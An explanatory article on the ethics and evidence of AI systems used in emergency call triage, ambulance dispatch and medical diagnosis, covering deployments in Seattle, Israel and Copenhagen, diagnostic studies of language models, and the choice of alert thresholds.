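# Autonomous AI in emergency response and medical diagnosis: the ethical questions

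## What do these systems decide, and when do they decide alone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in emergency care and medical diagnosis is software that estimates how ill a person is likely to be from a phone call, vital signs or a scan. Ambulance services use these estimates to decide which caller gets the next vehicle. Emergency departments use them to decide which waiting patients to see first, and radiology departments use them to decide which images doctors should read first. Developers train most of this software on the records of earlier patients. The ethical debate concerns the software's mistakes, who suffers from them, who is responsible for the harm, and which decisions humans should continue to make.

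Much of that debate is about triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care or by who should get a scarce resource first. Triage is far older than AI. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and dispatchers at emergency call centres do it by telephone when they decide whether, when and to whom to send an ambulance.

### From a call to a decision

Suppose a woman in Seattle dials 911 because her father feels weak and dizzy. A Fire Department dispatcher answers, and software from the Danish company Corti monitors the call, as it does all of the department's emergency medical calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Chenais, Lagarde and Gil-Jardiné, 2023) describes how Corti's cardiac arrest detector works: one model turns the speech into text, and another estimates, second by second, whether the call so far points to an arrest. A classifier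 like this produces a score, and the software treats the call as a cardiac arrest if the score is above a threshold.

During 911 calls in Seattle, software assesses whether the caller can do without an immediate ambulance. If it classifies the caller as able to wait, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests a transfer to a Texas nurse line run by the city's ambulance contractor. The dispatcher can ignore the message and send an ambulance. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, reports that transferred callers may wait hours for any ambulance the nurse orders, because the city's usual time standards do not cover the nurse line.

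Software can also decide whose scan is read first, while a specialist still makes the diagnosis. Clark and Severn, in *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency health care* (2023), describe a programme at the McGill University Health Centre in Montreal, whose specialists read images from a remote community in northern Quebec. The software looks for conditions that can kill quickly, such as a collapsed lung, a perforated bowel or a stroke, and sends those images straight to the specialist on duty, who can alert the hospital treating the patient.

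### What the threshold does

Four measures describe how well such a system sorts people. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented example in which 50 of 1,000 callers are critically ill and a system flags the callers it rates as critical. The low share of very sick people is realistic. Denver's emergency line takes about 140,000 calls a year, and the city's chief paramedic told CBS Colorado (*Denver launches new pilot program to improve emergency response times*, 2026) that most of them do not involve anyone critically ill or injured.

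| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three flags are false alarms, despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because healthy callers outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1. If half the callers were critically ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 90%.

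The five critically ill callers whom the system clears are cases of under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. The 95 false alarms are over-triage, the opposite error. Lowering the threshold reduces under-triage but increases over-triage. Suppose a lower threshold catches 48 of the 50 sick callers but also flags 190 of the healthy ones. Three more people get help in time, but there are 95 more unnecessary urgent responses. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad each error is and what else the ambulances could have been doing, which these figures don't show.

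The meaning of a flag also differs between systems. Seattle's software flags callers who seem well enough for the nurse line, so a false flag is the dangerous error, while a missed one only sends an ambulance to someone who didn't need one. A reader needs to know what a system flags to interpret a claim of "90% sensitivity" in a vendor's leaflet.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Most deployed systems only advise, so nothing happens until a person accepts the output. Others act at once, but a person can reverse the action. An autonomous system's output takes effect without anyone reviewing that case.

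Seattle's system is advisory. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a city council committee in September 2026 that the choice to use the nurse line "still rests with the dispatcher" (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*), and the department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt. But calls sent to the nurse line rose after the prompts began. Corti's publicity quoted the department's medical director as crediting the technology with a 50% rise, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. That is still a large shift in who gets an ambulance straight away, though the prompts may not have caused all of it.

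When someone calls Magen David Adom (MDA), Israel's national ambulance service, software automatically assigns the closest ambulance. In JNS's *MDA’s command center coordinates Israel’s emergency response* (2026), a paramedic at the national dispatch centre explains that this applies to the first basic life support ambulance, which provides less specialised care than a mobile intensive care unit, and that staff oversee the assignment and can change it. The automation is meant to save time by getting a vehicle moving without the call first passing from one person to another. Finding the nearest vehicle is also a narrower task than judging how ill somebody is. But if staff rarely have time to reconsider an assignment, the software is in practice making the decision, even though they have the formal power to override it.

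So far, AI systems most often operate fully on their own where the stakes look low. In Norfolk, Virginia, a voice agent answers the city's non-emergency line and now handles more than 40% of those calls by itself, according to the call centre's manager in WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. He hopes this will speed up emergency responses, but gave no data to show that it has. Medicine has a few autonomous systems with more at stake, including software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and, in a Utah pilot, software that renews some prescriptions.

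Classifying a call as "non-emergency" is a triage decision, though, and on these lines the software often makes it. Kitsap County, west of Seattle, uses a voice agent named Ava, from the Seattle company Aurelian. KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a caller thinks she is following a drunk driver. Ava marks the conversation as a potential emergency and transfers her to a dispatcher. If the software had missed the danger, no dispatcher would have been on the line to notice, and the caller would have had to hang up and dial 911 herself. So even an agent that mostly handles stolen purses and parking complaints makes an occasional decision of the most serious kind, and its errors there would be under-triage.

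### Where the tools are in use

Emergency call centres in the United States have taken up AI quickly. In December, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating it. That figure includes centres that are only evaluating a tool, so the share with a working system must be lower. The 740 emergency communications professionals in the survey wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

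Recent deployments mostly follow that pattern. KOAA's *Colorado Springs Police Department launches AI system* describes a system that the city began testing in April 2026 and has since launched. People still answer every 911 call while software transcribes and translates in the background, but an agent called S.A.R.A.H. answers non-emergency calls first. Callers can still ask for a person. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, divides the work the same way, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One tool checks that dispatchers have collected the details they need on emergency calls. Another, Ava, has processed more than 200,000 non-emergency calls since late 2024 and ranks them by urgency. When the station's reporter made a test call about a car in a fire lane, Ava replied that a dispatcher would review it, so a person would be involved,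 but only after the software had taken the details. Ramos, a police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that a wholly automated 911 dispatcher is "not here yet".

Seattle may soon expand or suspend its system. Its medical director said in 2025 that the next step was to turn the prompts on for more serious calls. Since then the city council has questioned the programme, and fire officials have said that the University of Washington is evaluating it. In November 2026 EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo warning of possible bias had gone unaddressed, and that experts wanted the city to suspend the system until a public evaluation was complete.

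Israel has the widest range of uses in one country. By its own count, MDA took more than 2 million emergency calls and sent teams to about 1.9 million incidents in the Hebrew year that ended in September 2026 (JNS, *MDA emergency vehicles were dispatched 1,911,412 times in 5786*, 2026). At that volume, even a rare fault in automatic assignment could affect many people. *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel* (Waitzman and Abramowitz, 2026) lists further systems in hospitals. Sheba Medical Center developed software that predicts cardiac events while a patient is in transit, Ichilov Hospital combined paramedics' reports with its own records in a trauma dashboard, and Barzilai Medical Center used AI in dispatch during the war that began in October 2023. Waitzman and Abramowitz found no comprehensive national framework for overseeing any of these uses.

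United Hatzalah, a separate volunteer service, uses AI to forecast where the next emergencies will occur, based on past calls, traffic, weather and the make-up of the population. Crews then wait nearby before anyone has called. An official of the service told i24NEWS that the forecasts are about 90% accurate (*United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*). This is the service's own figure, and it means little unless we know how large an area and how long a period each forecast covers. Positioning crews is also a way of allocating care, because an ambulance that waits in one neighbourhood is further from the others.

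Chenais and her co-authors found that 16 American hospitals were using a triage tool named KATE by 2023, and that no study of its effect on patients had been published. Clark and Severn's survey of Canada from the same year includes CHARTWatch, a program at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that gathers 100 pieces of information about each patient every hour and estimates the patient's risk of death or intensive care within two days. The survey also lists a tool at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children meant to order tests based on a child's symptoms on arrival, before a physician has seen the child. Both surveys are old for this technology, and they are a better guide to the kinds of task hospitals have tried using AI for than to how many hospitals use it now.

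### Why these decisions raise particular problems

Illness and a model's score both vary by degree, but the action that follows is usually all or nothing, such as whether to send an ambulance now. A caller just below the threshold may be about as ill as one just above it and still wait hours longer. A physician who is unsure can often order another test and see the patient again next week, but a dispatcher usually has no time to do so. Services automate these decisions to save time, so a safeguard that requires someone to stop and think removes part of the benefit.

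Mistakes are hard to undo. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in Seattle, and the dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. According to a lawsuit by her estate, she waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times, and died without receiving care. The ambulance contractor settled the lawsuit in 2026. AI played no part in the transfer, because the live prompts began only in December 2023. But the prompts now steer callers to the same line, under the same relaxed time standards, and the city does not track how long they wait.

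A false alarm on a scan mainly burdens the person scanned, with worry and further tests, whereas a false alarm in dispatch takes a vehicle away from somebody else, who may never learn why help came late. A dispatch service therefore cannot simply set its threshold so low that it misses nobody. Denver had been treating almost all 911 calls as urgent, and in 2023, 2024 and 2025 its ambulances fell short of their target, which was to arrive within nine minutes 90% of the time. Diagnostic software can also make other patients wait, though to a lesser degree, because specialists have limited time and moving one image to the front of the queue moves the others back.

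*Which Technologies Should Be Used to Improve Prehospital Emergency Services?* (Görgens, 2025) describes an autonomous drone that arrives first at a disaster and finds three equally critically injured patients. Should it help the one it reached first, the youngest with the fewest other illnesses, or the one with insurance? Better medical prediction would not help, since their injuries are equally critical. Somebody has to choose a rule, and if the drone is autonomous, they have to choose it before the disaster.

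### What researchers had studied by mid-2025

Scholars have written a fair amount about these problems, but with little evidence from live use. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage and resource allocation* (2025), from Yonsei University in Seoul, is a scoping review, which maps what a field has covered without grading the quality of each study. The review searched five databases for work in English since January 2020, found 444 records and kept 27 papers. Thirteen were themselves reviews and eight were retrospective, meaning they ran models on old data. Only four collected new data prospectively, two through surveys and two through interviews. None was a prospective clinical study of AI triage, which would follow what happens to patients sorted with the software's help. At least one such study exists outside the 27 papers, a randomised trial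 in Swedish ambulance dispatch.

The papers broadly agreed on the dangers (loss of privacy, bias, too much reliance on the machine, unclear responsibility) and on a remedy, keeping a human in charge of the final decision. The Yonsei researchers thought this remedy needed more work, because persuasive software can steer its users' decisions even when they formally have the final say. They found little discussion of that risk, of generative AI (which produces new text or speech), or of involving patients and the public in judging these systems.

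The search closed on 18 July 2025. Colorado Springs and Kitsap County put conversational agents on their telephone lines in 2026, so the limited coverage of generative AI is a more practical problem now than when it was first noted.

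## How often are the decisions right?

In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a large language model, which is software that learns to produce text by processing vast amounts of it, diagnosed real emergency patients from their notes better than two physicians did. The study used the notes available at triage for 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients (67.1%), and the physicians did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%), according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). With so few patients, each percentage is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

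### Diagnosis from emergency notes

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, describes the method. The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period and gave their notes to o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024. The model and the two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at triage, again after an emergency doctor had examined the patient, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care.

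Two more physicians, both co-authors of the study, read each patient's full record, including later visits, to determine the true diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. When they tried to guess the source, they answered "can't tell" for more than 80% of the lists, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the result. The early version covers 79 patients, and its figures differ slightly from the published ones.

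| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrinks from 11 points at triage to 4 at admission. Brodeur and his co-authors think this suggests that the model helps most when information is scarce. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things), Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, suggests that the lead may shrink because both physicians were internists, who usually meet patients at admission and have little practice at triage. No emergency physicians took part, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

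The notes were real and untidy, which makes this a harder test than the polished cases in medical exams, as co-author Adam Rodman stresses in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). But the model had only text, with no scans, no heart tracing and "no patient in front of you", as Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. If someone was struggling to breathe, the model had that information only if a nurse had written it down. The triage notes also contained the nurse's own presumptive diagnosis and urgency rating, so a person had done the triage before the model started.

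Panthagani's main objection is that diagnostic accuracy is the wrong measure of triage. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain first tries to rule out whatever could kill them. The doctor's list of five diagnoses might therefore include several rare but deadly conditions and leave out heartburn, even if heartburn is the most likely cause. That list would count as a failure in the study if the patient turned out to have heartburn. Panthagani would rather know how often the software misses a deadly condition.

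Brodeur and his colleagues tested o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, on 18 teaching cases with "cannot-miss" diagnoses. At the triage stage, it listed a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses, which was not significantly better than the doctors or an older model, GPT-4. The study therefore found no clear advantage in avoiding the errors that matter most at triage, though 18 cases are too few to rule one out.

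The emergency sample has another gap: it included only patients whom the hospital admitted. It excluded everyone whom doctors sent home, whether they were well or had an emergency that everyone missed. The study therefore can't estimate how often the model would wrongly reassure people or raise the alarm about healthy ones. OpenAI has released stronger models since o1 that may well do better on the same notes, but they would not fill these gaps.

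Rodman told Narang (2026) that deploying the model might not make a difference to patient care. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without it, as trials in Copenhagen and Sweden have done for emergency dispatch software.

### Screening without a doctor

Most autonomous systems are designed for narrower questions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

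The trial behind the authorisation recruited people with diabetes at primary care clinics, and specialists at a separate reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes. The software exceeded the targets for sensitivity and specificity the researchers had set in advance. In one respect this is better evidence than the Boston study, because the trial tested the decision the software would actually make, in the kind of clinic where it would be used.

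Results in everyday use also depend on what happens when the software can't read a photograph. It then gives no diagnosis, and leaving a case undecided in this way is called abstention. Suppose 100 people in a clinic have the disease, and the software can read the photographs of 90 of them and flags 81 of those 90. Its sensitivity is 90% on readable photographs, but it has found only 81% of the people with the disease. The ten people whose photographs it couldn't read still need to get a specialist appointment and attend it.

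Reading chest X-rays is a broader task, since one image can show many diseases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some normal chest X-rays by itself. It signs off only those it rates as clearly normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. The dangerous mistake is a missed disease, so its makers need a very strict threshold, and radiologists still have to read many normal images as a result.

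In many European countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, software sorted the images by cancer risk, and a single radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. Radiologists had much less work and found at least as many cancers as with standard double reading. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist in most cases, but it did not test replacing both, because a radiologist still read every image.

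In all three kinds of screening, the software is used to answer a fixed question about a standard image, which stays on file for later checking. Retinal damage also tends to develop slowly, so damage missed in one year's photograph may be found in the next. A caller with a failing heart can't wait for a mistake to be caught later. Good results in screening are therefore only weak evidence of how well software would do in emergency triage.

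### Chatbots that advise patients

Millions of people already ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, describes a test of the tool that its researchers published in *Nature Medicine* that February. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran each scenario in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations.

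In one study, ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases classed as emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, reports that it also overstated the urgency of many non-urgent cases and classified only 35% of them correctly. When somebody in the scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

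OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people normally use the tool. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), at Macquarie University in Sydney and the New South Wales health service, then examined the study's released data. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they point out that the 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 scenarios. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In each pair, one includes measurements and the other gives only symptoms and history.

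ChatGPT Health answered 16 variants of each of the four scenarios and under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 answers (52%). That average combines very different results for asthma (28 of 32 answers, or 88%) and ketoacidosis (5 of 32, or 16%). A physician who reviewed the asthma case for the replication also doubted that the patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues next gave six other models the basic form of the same four scenarios. They varied the wording of the case and the kind of answer they asked for.

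| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers scored as under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The scoring explains part of this spread. The original study used four levels of urgency, with no level between "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". In free text, the models often told patients to be seen the same day, and to go straight to an emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was above a certain level. The scorers had to assign that advice to one of the four levels, and they usually chose 24–48 hours. About 60% of all free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and in a real conversation the patient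 could have replied.

This makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail real patients, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. All six models did badly on the asthma case when it included no measurements, no matter how the researchers asked. The researchers also did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Telling patients to "be seen today" is also bad advice if they need treatment within an hour.

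Real patients may get worse advice than tests on written scenarios suggest, because the scenarios already contain the relevant facts. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, summarises a trial by Bean and colleagues that tested this. The researchers gave participants a medical scenario and randomly assigned them to use either a language model or their usual sources to decide what care to seek. The model gave accurate advice when it received the scenario directly. Its accuracy fell dramatically when participants described the scenario in their own words, partly because they left out details and partly because the model gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar descriptions differently.

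A chatbot could avoid some of these problems by asking better questions. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built one that chooses a medical flowchart to match the patient's complaint. In simulated cases, it chose the right flowchart about 84% of the time. Doctors can inspect a flowchart in advance, which they can't do with questions a language model generates during the conversation. But if the chatbot picks the wrong flowchart, it may follow every step correctly and still not ask about the symptom that matters.

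A model's stated confidence is not much help in spotting its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave high confidence ratings for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic, a company whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, also sold them a model that predicts sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save the patient, but the first signs resemble those of many milder illnesses. The model repeatedly scored each patient's risk and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it when there was still little independent evidence of its accuracy.

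In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on patients at their hospital. The model missed most of the patients who developed sepsis. Most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, so doctors would have had to check many people to find one case. It was also much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it than Epic had reported.

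The model's alerts could also come too late to help, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors often do when they already suspect an infection. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and a model flags 60 of them, including 45 whom doctors are already treating. The model's sensitivity is 60%, but only 15 of its alerts could change a patient's care. To measure how much the alerts help, a hospital would need to count only those that come before doctors act.

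Epic has since revised the model to depend less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before using it. Local training should help, since patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals. But it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result in Michigan would not guarantee one in Texas.

### Predictions that make themselves true

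The Michigan researchers could find the cases the sepsis model missed because those patients went on to develop sepsis. Some errors can't be found this way. If software predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withhold intensive treatment, and the patient may die for lack of it. The prediction then looks correct in the record. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth.

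van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed mathematically that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays good. An invented example with 200 patients shows how. At first every patient receives intensive treatment. The model flags 100 of them as likely to die, and 60 of those do die, as do 20 of the 100 whom it does not flag.

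The hospital then starts using the model. In one version, the hospital withholds intensive treatment from the next 100 flagged patients to save beds for people with better prospects, and 90 of them die. In another, it gives the flagged patients extra care, and 30 die. The unflagged patients receive the same treatment throughout.

| | Before the model is in use | Treatment withheld from flagged patients | Extra care for flagged patients |
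|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Deaths among 100 unflagged patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 82% | 60% |
| Specificity | 67% | 89% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 90% | 30% |

All three measures of accuracy improve when withholding treatment causes 30 extra deaths, and get worse when extra care prevents 30 deaths. A hospital that judged the model only by these measures would keep the harmful policy and abandon the helpful one.

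Checking a model's calibration can catch the problem. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 60 of every 100 patients given a 60% risk die. In the example, a model that still gave flagged patients a 60% risk would be wrong once 90% of them had died. But many developers update their models with recent records. After an update, the model would give the next flagged patients a 90% risk. If the hospital continued to withhold treatment, that figure would be correct, and the check would miss the problem.

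van Amsterdam and colleagues draw a surprising conclusion about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, it has not improved anybody's outcome on average at any level of risk. In the example, 60 of the 100 flagged patients would have to die both before and after, so whatever doctors did differently made no overall difference to that group. Stable accuracy sounds reassuring, but a model that helps doctors save the patients it flags should see its original predictions fail.

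The Science Media Centre quotes an expert who imagines a less extreme case. Doctors use a tool to predict which patients would benefit from intensive rehabilitation. Places are limited, so they reserve them for the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, which makes the tool's predictions look correct.

The prediction may also have been correct all along, but the hospital has no way to check. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (BMJ, 2021), by Mayli Mertens and three co-authors, discusses predictions about patients' neurological recovery. Suppose that every patient from whom doctors withdraw treatment would have died anyway. The predictions then harmed nobody, but the hospital can't know that, because it never sees what would have happened with treatment. A wrong prediction looks the same as a correct one, so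 the doctors can't learn from their mistakes.

Old patient records can mislead a model trained on them. Krijthe, Peek and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that developers usually train these models on data that include patients who had already received the treatment the model will help decide on. If doctors rushed patients with a certain symptom into intensive care and most survived, the model may learn that the symptom is harmless. A triage system that then made such patients wait would deny them the care that kept earlier patients alive. To avoid this, developers have to estimate how a patient would fare with and without the treatment, which is harder than predicting what usually happens.

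### Is a better average enough?

If a system is right more often than clinicians at some task, there is a case for letting it act alone soon, because patients suffer from human errors during the wait for more evidence. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the head of one medical AI start-up thinks it already borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to use the most advanced models for second opinions. His claim is about advice to doctors, but the argument about delay also applies to autonomous systems.

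Suppose that clinicians triaging 10,000 patients make 600 errors, 20 of them fatal, and that an AI system triaging the same patients makes 400 errors, 15 of them fatal. In a service that sees a million patients a year, delaying the switch to the system by a year for further trials would result in 500 more deaths. We would never learn which patients the switch would have saved, but their deaths would matter as much as deaths that the software caused.

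The first reply is that overall accuracy does not measure deaths. If 30 of the system's 400 errors were fatal, it would still be right more often than the clinicians, but it would cause 1,000 more deaths a year. We can't tell from the Boston study which of these situations we are in, because it counted correct diagnoses and scored a missed case of heartburn the same as a missed heart attack.

Measuring rare errors takes far more cases. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A system that handled 76 emergencies without a miss could still miss about 4% of them. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to handle about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. Developers can collect many of these cases without risk by running the software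 silently, with nobody acting on its predictions, and comparing those predictions with what happens to the patients.

A system that causes fewer deaths in total can still fail patients whom clinicians would have saved. Suppose that five of its 15 fatal errors involve patients whom any nurse would have recognised as gravely ill. These five die because the service switched to software. The system also saves ten patients whom the clinicians would have missed, and those ten have just as strong a claim to be saved. Some would require a system to at least match clinicians on every kind of error, including obvious ones like these, before it acts alone. In this example, that rule would save the five but let the ten die.

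A service can often avoid that choice by finding out which patients the software tends to miss. It can then send those patients to a nurse and leave the rest to the software, which might save all 15. But Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre, points out that the Boston study did not analyse where, or for which patients, the model fails. Until developers have done that analysis for a triage system, the argument from delay supports using it as a second opinion much better than letting it act alone. The argument is stronger where no clinician is available, because the alternative may be a long wait with no decision at all.

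## Who chooses which errors to accept?

Suppose software monitoring an emergency call estimates a 6% chance that the patient's heart has stopped. Somebody has to decide whether that is enough to send an ambulance. The answer depends on how much worse it is to miss a cardiac arrest than to send an ambulance to someone who has only fainted.

### How a threshold weighs two errors

Let *p* be the probability that a caller has an emergency, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss, where "cost" includes every kind of harm. If the service sends an ambulance, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Sending is the better choice when *pC*<sub>FN</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, which rearranges to:

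*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

The people choosing which errors to accept only have to say how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid one miss. They don't have to put a price on a death, because only the relative harm of the two errors matters.

| How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 28 | 3.4% |
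| 99 | 1% |

Anyone who knows the level of risk at which a service acts can work out how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm, even if the service has never discussed that ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, which means considering a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a patient would have a biopsy only if his risk were 20% or more, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad.

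*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends this reasoning to include further tests. A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats at once if it is above a higher one, and orders a test if it is in between. A dispatcher's nearest equivalent to a test is asking the caller another question, but a patient in cardiac arrest may not have time for it.

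The ratio can also determine which of two systems is better. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies. In one of them, by Wang and colleagues, software was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%). The software over-triaged fewer patients (31.1% against 45.7%) but under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). In 1,000 calls, that means 146 fewer over-triaged patients and 14 more under-triaged ones. If under-triage is more than about ten times as bad as over-triage, the specialists made better decisions overall, despite their lower accuracy.

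All this assumes that the software's probabilities are correct. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten wouldn't change how it ranks patients, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and decline a biopsy. Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies that developed new dispatch models had checked the models' calibration. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, suggest that a hospital can pick the threshold that would have worked best on a sample of its own past cases, even if the software's scores aren't accurate probabilities. The hospital would have to do this again whenever the relationship between scores and outcomes changed.

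### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a cardiac arrest detector on live calls to Copenhagen's emergency service between September 2018 and December 2019. If the software's estimate of the risk passed a preset threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert gave no explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore it. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

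The service received 226,130 calls, but the model processed only 169,049 because the servers couldn't handle the load. It flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of these to two groups, one in which the dispatcher saw the alert and one in which the system hid it. They then used a national registry to check which patients had had an arrest. After excluding false alarms and some other calls, such as those where cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) had already begun, they had 654 left.

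| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, so it can't rule out a smaller one. They concluded that dispatchers had not followed the alerts, which is more a problem of human supervision than of prediction.

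The model itself did better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests. Of the calls it processed, 1,110 involved cardiac arrests that the registry confirmed and no ambulance crew had witnessed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85.0% | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 99.6% | 55.8% |

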